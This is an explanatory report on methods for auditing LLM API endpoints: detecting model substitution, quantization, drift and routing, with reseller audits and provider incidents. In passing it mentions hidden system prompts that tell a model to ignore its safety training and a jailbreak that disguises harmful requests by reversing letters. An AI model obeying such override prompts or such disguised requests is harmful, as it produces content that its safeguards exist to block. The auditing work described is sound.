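Model Equality Testing sends an endpoint the same prompt about ten times, and its prompts are fragments of Wikipedia, which most customers don't send. A dishonest provider could look for this pattern and answer those requests with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose requests look like normal traffic. It takes prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sends each one to the endpoint only once. The auditor instead runs a trusted copy of the model on their own computer 100 times for each prompt.

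The auditor then scores every answer. At each step the local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer whose four tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 1st scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4, or about 0.27. Answers with less probable tokens get higher scores. Zhu and colleagues compared five scoring rules and found that this one separated models best.

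The test then ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones, breaking ties at random. If 73 of the 100 local answers have lower scores, its rank is 0.73. When the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer comes from the same distribution as the local ones, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the ranks should lie between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This holds whatever the prompts are about, so an auditor can use ordinary questions. A different model tends to choose words that are unlikely under the local model, which makes the ranks bunch towards 1. If the endpoint uses a lower temperature, they bunch towards 0.

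A standard formula, the Cramér–von Mises statistic, measures how far n ranks are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where rᵢ is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, the evenly spread ranks 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give about 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if a value as large as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time with an honest endpoint.

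Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with Model Equality Testing, giving each test 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized copy between 0% and 100%, plotted power against that share, and reported the area under the curve. A test that always detected even the smallest share would score close to 1, and a test that never exceeded its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

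| Model | Quantized copy | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B | 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test did better on all three 4-bit copies, though only slightly on Llama. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of these small models, and results on mathematics and programming questions were broadly similar. A provider that quantizes a small model to 8 bits is therefore unlikely to be caught by a test of 100 requests. The customer probably loses little, but the provider still hasn't delivered what it advertised.

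Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B on just 500 examples, either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers, and the rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data. It outperformed Model Equality Testing in all of these comparisons. It was also sensitive to hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety training, with areas between 0.86 and 0.90, even though the weights were the advertised ones.

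The rank test is also less prone to false alarms caused by a missing space. Zhu and colleagues tested a commercial endpoint for Mistral-7B that left out the space at the start of each answer. This moved every character by one position, so the Hamming kernel in Model Equality Testing found few matches, and that test flagged the endpoint in every trial. The rank test flagged it in only 19%. After the researchers restored the space, Model Equality Testing flagged it in 21%. When a model was moved to a different type of graphics processor, the rank test flagged it in only 6% to 9% of trials. The rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at Nebius and Novita in at least 96% of trials, although this doesn't show what the companies had changed.

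### Finding a trusted reference

An equality test is only as reliable as its reference sample. For an open-weight model, an auditor can run the weights locally, but must also prepare the prompt the same way the provider does. The standard Llama-3.1 template inserted the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that their prompts' token counts differed from those the endpoints reported, and switched to the older Llama-3 template, which matched. Otherwise, they might have flagged honest providers because of a date line that those providers never added.

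Another obstacle is that the largest models, which customers have most reason to rent, are the hardest to check independently. Gao and colleagues could not run Llama-3.1 405B, so they could only compare four companies' endpoints with one another. If two endpoints disagree, at least one of them differs from the original, but the comparison doesn't show which. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that the developer's guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, specifies at least 16 high-end graphics processors for one common configuration. Their test avoids this expense by using a trusted endpoint as the reference, so it has to assume that the endpoint is authentic.

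For closed models such as GPT or Claude, the best reference is usually the developer's own endpoint. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited shadow APIs (unofficial resellers that don't document where requests go) by comparing their answers with the official model's, but warned that passing does not prove a reseller serves the model faithfully. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, shows that the comparison can take few tokens. He asked models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, because each model favors some answers over others in a characteristic pattern. With 40 such questions in four languages, the test could be set to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With eight questions and about 120 requests, both rates were 10.6%. The impostors were different models, so these figures do not show that the method can detect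 a quantized version of the same model.

Outsiders can test a reseller's endpoint by comparing it with the developer's, but for a closed model they have no reference for testing the developer's own endpoint. As *From Models to Services* (2026) notes, statistical tests can then only compare the endpoint with its own past answers. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking makes this cheaper. If a company quantized a closed model before launch and never changed it again, no such test could reveal the quantization. The model's name would not obviously be false, since the developer decides what it refers to. It would be misleading if the company had published safety tests or benchmark scores from the unquantized version, but an outsider would need the company's own records to find that out.

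## What have audits of resellers and gateways found?

In 2025 and 2026, several research teams compared resellers' endpoints with the developers' own. In every audit, some endpoints closely matched the official ones and others clearly did not, but the cause of a mismatch was usually uncertain.

### Shadow APIs in published research

Shadow APIs exist largely because the official endpoints are expensive or unavailable in some countries. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models*, by researchers in Germany and Canada, counts a reseller as a shadow API only if it uses its own accounts to sell closed models in restricted regions and does not document its routes. This excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routes.

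The researchers found these services by examining code released with research papers, starting with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model through an endpoint, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, found more projects and services, and repeated the process until nothing new appeared. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who didn't disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

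The full audit ran from September to December 2025 and covered eight models on each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H. LLMmap, the fingerprinting tool with eight fixed questions, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their fingerprints were much further from the stored ones than those of the official endpoints.

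The best-supported mismatch is at service H, which charged 9% more than OpenAI. The answers from its GPT-4o-mini endpoint most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Model Equality Testing also found a difference, and the endpoint scored much lower than OpenAI's on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4% for the real GPT-4o-mini. The two models scored almost the same on GPQA's science questions (42.9% and 44.6%), so a customer who checked only those might not have noticed the difference.

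Other matches are less credible. The GPT-5 endpoints at services A and E most resembled GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, but their AIME accuracy was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official endpoint's. A model that small is very unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 at competition mathematics. LLMmap always picks a model from its list, and neither match was close, so these endpoints may have been running something else, possibly GPT-5 with altered instructions.

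In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a more expensive model than the one the service claimed to sell. Service E charged $0.07 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its answers looked like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Google charged $0.30. A mix-up over model names or a fingerprinting error would explain this better than an attempt to save money.

### Right fingerprint, wrong answers

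LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, Google's endpoint scored 83.82%, while all three services scored about 37%. The services also scored at least 40 percentage points lower than Google's endpoint on a test of legal reasoning.

The researchers conjecture that the services ran the real model but reduced the amount of thinking it could do before answering, which would save money and leave the fingerprint intact. Each of the three services agreed with Google's endpoint on about 49.6% of the medical questions. Three operators cutting costs independently would be unlikely to produce the same figure, so a shared supplier, or a setting that all three handled in the same way, seems more likely.

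### "Consistent with" substitution

*Real Money, Fake Models* describes its fingerprint results as "consistent with" substitution because a match is only a probable identification. It uses the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint sold under one model's name has another model's fingerprint, but states that the term implies nothing about the operator's intent. A reseller may buy access from another reseller without knowing which model it is passing on.

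To check their methods, the researchers built six endpoints. Three ran the advertised model, and three ran substitutes like those the audit had suggested, such as GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 3%, and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing had a false-positive rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

If LLMmap's 3% error rate held for real resellers, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average. But resellers may add instructions or change settings, which could make the rate much higher. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran LLMmap on 16 endpoints that were serving the right model, and it wrongly flagged five. At that rate, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints. When they varied the system prompt, the temperature and the retrieved text, LLMmap wrongly flagged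 19 of 30 honest endpoints and Model Equality Testing flagged 29. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the error rates they found are too far above 3% to ignore. The 45.83% figure is better evidence of how many endpoints behaved unusually than of how many ran another model.

### GateScope's audit of ten gateways

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten unnamed commercial gateways. Their tool, GateScope, examines answer content, a 25-turn conversation, billing and response times.

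For the first test, GateScope asks questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and tells the model to list its reasoning steps in a fixed format. It records features such as whether the answer is correct and the number and length of the steps. A separate classifier for each of 24 models then predicts whether the answers came from that model. On the model developers' own endpoints, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.968, where 1 would mean no false identifications and no misses. They didn't misidentify any of five other models as one of the 24.

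The table shows the share of answers that GateScope attributed to the requested model:

| Model requested | Official endpoint | Gateways offering it | Best gateway | Median gateway | Worst gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 95% | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 97% | 89% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 96% | 87% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 6 | 97% | 77% | 58% |

GateScope relies on correctness and the form of the reasoning, so a gateway that shortened GPT-5's thinking could get a low score without switching models. The 13% therefore does not mean that the gateway sent 87% of GPT-5 requests to another model. The best gateways matched the official endpoints, so passing requests through an intermediary need not distort the answers.

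The 25-turn conversation tests for silent truncation. Language models keep no memory between requests, so a program has to resend the whole conversation each time, and a gateway could save money by dropping the early turns. GateScope begins by telling the model that it is a toy expert whose favourite toy is LEGO. After some talk about plastics, it checks the model's memory and changes the favourite toy to Transformers. It then discusses electric vehicles, and in the last two turns asks for the model's profession and favourite toy.

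Over five conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4o endpoint passed all 15 memory checks and the worst gateway passed six. That gateway reported about 137,000 input tokens, close to the 139,000 on OpenAI's endpoint, so if it was dropping part of the conversation, it was still counting those tokens. It also returned four system fingerprints, whereas OpenAI's endpoint returned one, so a change of model could also explain the failed checks. The test is less useful for weaker models, since OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini endpoint passed only eight checks and one gateway that sold the model passed 13.

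For the billing test, Lin and colleagues calculated what each gateway should have charged:

expected cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount for GPT-4o. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much.

The response times deserve little weight. Lin and colleagues measured them from one location and treat them only as supporting evidence, since a busy server or a slow network can also cause delays. The figures are also more regular than separate measurements would normally be. For GPT-4o on mathematics questions, one gateway's fastest, median and slowest times are all 2.24 times the official endpoint's, and other gateways have similarly constant ratios.

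### Extra tokens on the bill

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. They compared the resellers' reported token counts with those from the official endpoints, because multiplying reported tokens by listed prices cannot catch a reseller that reports too many tokens. For one short question, OpenAI's endpoint reported 36 input tokens and three resellers reported about 4,416. Across all the tests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint did for the same request. A hidden system prompt could account for the extra tokens, but so could false counting.

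Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of these five resellers, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens. Its GPT-6 Astra charges came to:

(63,575 × $1.50 + 756,388 × $0.15 + 25,011 × $7.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.396

The three terms are ordinary input, cached input and output. Cached input made up 29% of the cost, although the questions were short. The amount deducted from the account matched the reported usage to the cent, so a customer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

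Wu and colleagues also checked 3,332 answers to programming requests for malicious additions, such as links to harmful software, and found none. However, four resellers returned tool calls, which instruct the customer's program to take an action, even though the requests had forbidden them. The requests were harmless and self-contained, so they would not have triggered an attack that waits for a password or a long conversation.

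### Small samples and short observation windows

None of these audits sampled resellers at random. *Real Money, Fake Models* chose popular services, and Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, so the share of endpoints that failed can't be applied to the whole market. That share also varies between audits. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers, using questions at the edge of each model's knowledge. Six of the seven were for Claude models, while GPT-5.4 passed at all six resellers. Wu and colleagues flagged 14 of 36 in their first round because their answers differed in accuracy from the official endpoint's.

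The evidence on price is mixed. *Real Money, Fake Models* found no relationship between a service's prices and its loss of accuracy, but it covered only 24 endpoints. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers for Claude models at the same seven resellers. Answers differed from the reference about 16% of the time on the cheap tiers and 5% to 8% on the expensive ones. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A low price is probably a warning sign, but resellers that charge full price can have problems too.

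A single test's results can also go out of date within weeks. Wu and colleagues repeated their test 11 to 18 days later. Of the 14 endpoints that had failed, nine failed again and five passed. Two that had passed now failed. One of those two sometimes answered as if the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered correctly, possibly because some requests were reaching an older model. Other changes were small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the test on the official endpoints, so they can't say how many results would have changed anyway.

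In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared 15 pairs of providers selling the same model and detected differences in 14, which they attribute to quantization and low-level software.

The audits also provide little evidence about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose own endpoints served as the reference. A request to a shadow API that sells a fake GPT-5 may never reach OpenAI.

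### Consequences for published research

*Real Money, Fake Models* doesn't show that any of the 187 papers reached a wrong conclusion. It tested three of the 17 services in late 2025, and those three may have served different models at the time of the papers' experiments. The researchers withheld the papers' titles, allege no misconduct, and are notifying the authors. Nobody can now test what a service was running in 2023 or 2024, so some of the papers' results may never be traceable to a particular model.

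Safety research is especially vulnerable because a study may test whether a named model resists misuse. In one test, the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's endpoint and about 0.67 through the three services. A study that used any of these services would have made the model look safer than it was.

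When an experiment cannot use an official endpoint, the researchers advise publishing the address used, the model version and the date of access, mixing in fingerprinting questions every day or every few thousand requests, and releasing the raw answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a similar check, made up of 250 short multiple-choice requests to a reseller, costs less than five cents once the auditor has a reference sample. A reseller can also fail their test by changing only the system prompt or the sampling settings, but such a change could distort an experiment too.

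## Has the model behind the same name changed?

A company can retrain a model, rewrite its system prompt or move it to different servers while selling it under the same name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) calls this drift, and distinguishes it from substitution because the provider still considers the model the endpoint serves to be the same one.

### Changes that companies have confirmed

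Some providers deliberately change the model behind a name. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company upgraded the model behind deepseek-chat ten times between May 2024 and December 2025. A developer using that name throughout would have gone from a version of DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V3.2 without changing any code.

A version number in the name gives only limited assurance that the model behind it is unchanged. In August 2026 DeepSeek put a new release behind the existing name deepseek-v4-pro. On 10 September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily redirected that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. On the same day, DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for V4 Pro would also go to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. The company later dropped this plan in response to user demand, and V4 Pro stayed available. The original announcement still includes the plan, so a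 researcher who relied on it alone would wrongly record that V4 Pro had been redirected.

Other changes are accidents. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third could make the software that picks each token discard the most likely token.

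Anthropic began investigating in late August, after weeks of complaints. Its own evaluations had not caught the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checks only the final answer can miss the fault.

The three incidents with Grok in 2025 involved changes to its instructions. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI, which makes Grok, admitted that an earlier prompt had shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. In May, another altered prompt led Grok to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish its system prompts. In July, an update brought back old instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks and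 praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

The prompts xAI published turned out to be an incomplete record. One of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", but Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Behaviour can also change while the prompt stays the same. The Decoder reported that in April 2025 Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. Fine-tuning is one possible explanation.

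Attempts to measure change from outside go back at least to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Their study showed that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted substantially within months, according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). Chauvin and colleagues object that the study compared explicitly different versions. It is therefore good evidence that updates can disrupt an application, but it does not show that OpenAI altered a model while keeping the same version name.

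### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues also object to the cost of that approach, which takes thousands of queries. Their own method, log-probability tracking, sends an endpoint the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages. For each token i, it calculates the average log probability in an earlier set of responses (aᵢ) and in a later set (bᵢ), and then averages the gaps over all n tokens:

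S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 last week and have −0.56, −1.45 and −2.33 this week. The gaps are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.03, so their average, S, is 0.08. A permutation test randomly shuffles the responses between the two weeks and recomputes S many times. If S rarely reaches 0.08 in these shuffles, the endpoint has probably changed. Endpoints list only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some responses. The method then uses the lowest log probability listed in that response, because the missing token's log probability cannot be higher.

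Prompting a model with just the letter "x" can reveal a change made to, say, its medical answers, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. Prompts of 33 tokens did only about 1% better than "x".

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues took five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and made 58 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model scores higher than a comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs below assume that an auditor sends each method's prompts once an hour for a year, at the prices of GPT-4.1:

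| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 1 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Questions from an algebra benchmark | 100 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It could also detect the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas Model Equality Testing could detect deletion only when half the weights were gone. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights about as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

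The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-positive rate would raise more than 400 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This stricter threshold made the field study far less sensitive than the laboratory test, so it would have missed many small updates.

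It still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, though two of these appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three, or about one for every four years of monitoring an endpoint. The other seven providers, which serve open-weight models, had 34, or about one a year, so open weights do not guarantee that a hosted model stays the same.

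Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers, and none confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Prompts that produce a tie

Most endpoints return no log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these endpoints, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At temperature 0, an ordinary prompt gives the same first token every time, but with a border input the first token varies among the tied ones. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then only one of those tokens appears.

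Their main theorem concerns what happens as the temperature approaches zero. It measures how easily an ideal test could detect a small change, using a signal-to-noise ratio. When only two tokens matter, the square of this ratio is:

SNR² = p(1 − p) × g² / T²

Here p is the probability of the first token, T is the temperature, and g is how strongly the change affects the gap between the two scores. In a tie, p is always 0.5, so p(1 − p) stays at 0.25 and dividing by an ever smaller T² makes the ratio grow without limit. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the ratio falls to zero. For g = 1, the values are:

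| Temperature | Two tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | almost 0 |

The theorem applies only if the change affects the tied tokens differently. A change that raised both scores equally would preserve the tie, but almost no random change would do this.

Exact ties between two scores are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers attribute them to rounding and to small fluctuations between identical requests. To find ties, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. It then sends each chosen prompt 50 times for a reference sample, and later tests the endpoint by sending five of these prompts three times each.

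If two tokens are equally likely, three draws will return only one of them 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³). An auditor who raised an alarm whenever a token failed to appear would therefore wrongly flag an unchanged endpoint in a quarter of tests with one prompt. With five prompts, a token would be missing on at least one prompt in 76% of tests (1 − 0.75⁵).

B3IT avoids this by averaging a distance over the five prompts. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's share of the reference sample and its share of the new answers. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, the distance is 0.17 for a 2–1 result and 0.5 for a 3–0 result. An unchanged endpoint averages about 0.25 and reaches 0.5 only if all five prompts come out 3–0, which happens about once in 1,000 tests. If a change has broken all five ties, the average is 0.5 every time, or higher if new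 tokens appear.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year on an extended version of the earlier benchmark with nine models. A temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking costs less than B3IT, at $0.14 a year, because it sends one request an hour and B3IT sends 15.

The team surveyed 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. The survey left out expensive endpoints, so it gives little idea of how well the method would work on the leading closed models. B3IT failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token a customer sees is not the first one the model wrote.

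In a separate trial, the team monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule, which matters because more than 1,200 tests would produce about one score of 0.5 by chance.

One of the eight matched a public record. The changelog of Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, showed that on 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other companies may be related to a similar redirect that Together announced on 23 January, but this is a guess, and neither company had announced anything. The confirmed case shows that B3IT can detect a complete model swap on a real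 service, but the evidence that it can detect small updates still comes from laboratory tests.

Border inputs for one model are rarely border inputs for another, so an auditor has to search for them for each model and, ideally, after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints* avoids this search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all endpoints. It handles repeated testing with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. An auditor can multiply e-values from successive tests and stop at any time. If the endpoint never changes, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

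### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from either method shows that the endpoint's output probabilities have shifted, but not why. The pattern of the change sometimes suggests the cause. On one endpoint at Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues concluded that the provider had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. Usually, though, an outsider would need the provider's help to find the cause.

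An alarm also does not show that the answers got worse. Both methods measure how far the probabilities moved, and an improvement can move them as far as a fault can. In October 2026 DeepSeek updated the model behind the name deepseek-flash and reported large gains on benchmarks. A monitor would probably have raised the same alarm for that update as for one that lowered the scores.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence when a fault affects only some requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 traffic, a B3IT test of 15 requests would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a misconfigured server at least once. At the 16% peak, two or three of the 15 would have reached one, which might not have changed the average much. Log-probability tracking was not an option because Anthropic's endpoint did not return them.

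Both methods also examine only the start of an answer. If a provider shortened answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop sooner, the first token's probabilities might not change.

### Benchmarks and complaints of decline

Users often suspect that a company has quietly made a model worse, perhaps to save money at busy times. Benchmark trackers measure quality directly by giving a product the same tasks every day and counting how many it solves.

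The main weakness of these trackers is cost. DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a set of standard benchmarks, and according to Chauvin and colleagues it closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A cheap tracker is too noisy to be much use day to day. If it runs 50 tasks a day and the product solves about half, each day's score has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. Over 30 days, the margin falls to about 2.5 points, but by then a decline in the product has affected customers for weeks.

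MarginLab runs a tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Around the end of January 2026, qwesr123 reported in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. The result does not identify the cause, because Claude Code adds its own prompts, tools and settings to the model, and any of them could have changed.

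That possibility became concrete in the spring, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses could make the program seem frozen.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.
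- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Together with other prompt changes, this hurt the quality of its code, and one evaluation later showed a drop of 3%.

None of these changes affected Anthropic's endpoint, so a monitor sending "x" to that endpoint would not have detected them. A monitor of xAI's endpoint would probably have missed the Grok incidents too, because the altered prompts belonged to the version of Grok on X. The Claude Code changes don't explain MarginLab's January result, because the earliest came more than a month later.

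In both the 2025 and the 2026 cases, the users who complained were right that something had got worse. Anthropic's evaluations initially missed the problems, so a sustained rise in complaints is worth taking seriously. But complaints are poor evidence of the cause. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and it attributed the two episodes to bugs and misjudged product decisions.

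Outsiders have little evidence with which to check that denial. Even the monitoring of 189 endpoints was not designed to do so. It compared each 24-hour period with the next, so if a provider switched to a cheaper model every afternoon, both periods would contain the same mixture and S would barely change. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare busy hours with quiet ones.

Chauvin and colleagues see their method as a cheap alarm that can prompt a more thorough investigation. To measure a loss of quality, the auditor needs benchmark answers from before the change. A customer who hasn't already saved some usually can't collect them after the alarm, because the old version is no longer available.

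## Is a router sending some requests to another model?

If a router starts sending requests on one subject to another model, a product can answer differently on that subject even though none of its models has changed. Monitoring one endpoint with one fixed prompt would not reveal this. An investigator has to find out which requests the router sends to the other model and what triggers the switch.

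### GPT-5's announced router

OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5 router when it launched in August 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5 in ChatGPT as "a single auto-switching system", and the system card listed the models inside it: a main model, one that reasons for longer, smaller versions of both, and a "pro" version. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many users still assumed GPT-5 was one model. They complained about losing control over which model answered, and OpenAI fixed faults in the routing, brought back GPT-4o, an older favourite, and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Users could also now hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had written an answer (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*), a smaller change that matters more to an investigator.

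Outsiders could still only guess how the router worked. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman, but could not confirm, that it might sometimes split one query between models and join the results, which would explain contradictory answers. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 had used a router too.

### The safety router of September 2025

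On 2 September, OpenAI announced a second use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected.

On 27 September, users on X cited metadata from ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it was switching models without telling them. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges in which a user had given ChatGPT a persona called Nexus. For some answers, one metadata field showed that automatic switching was on, and another named the responding model as gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented.

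The messages that led to a switch were mild. One was an affectionate remark to Nexus, and another was a question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's. Lex also compared two similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model, gpt-5, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

The metadata is strong evidence that switches happened, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a label that would embarrass it. The evidence for what caused them is much weaker. The two requests differ in praise, use of a name, wording and place in the conversation, and Lex doesn't report repeating either one. All 48 exchanges also come from one user's log. Lex calls the evidence "irrefutable" and concludes that the router was policing emotional relationships with the chatbot, but the data also fit other explanations, such as a classifier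 that reacted to earlier messages.

The Decoder reported that other users got similar results and that a second label, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to appear when a request might involve something illegal.

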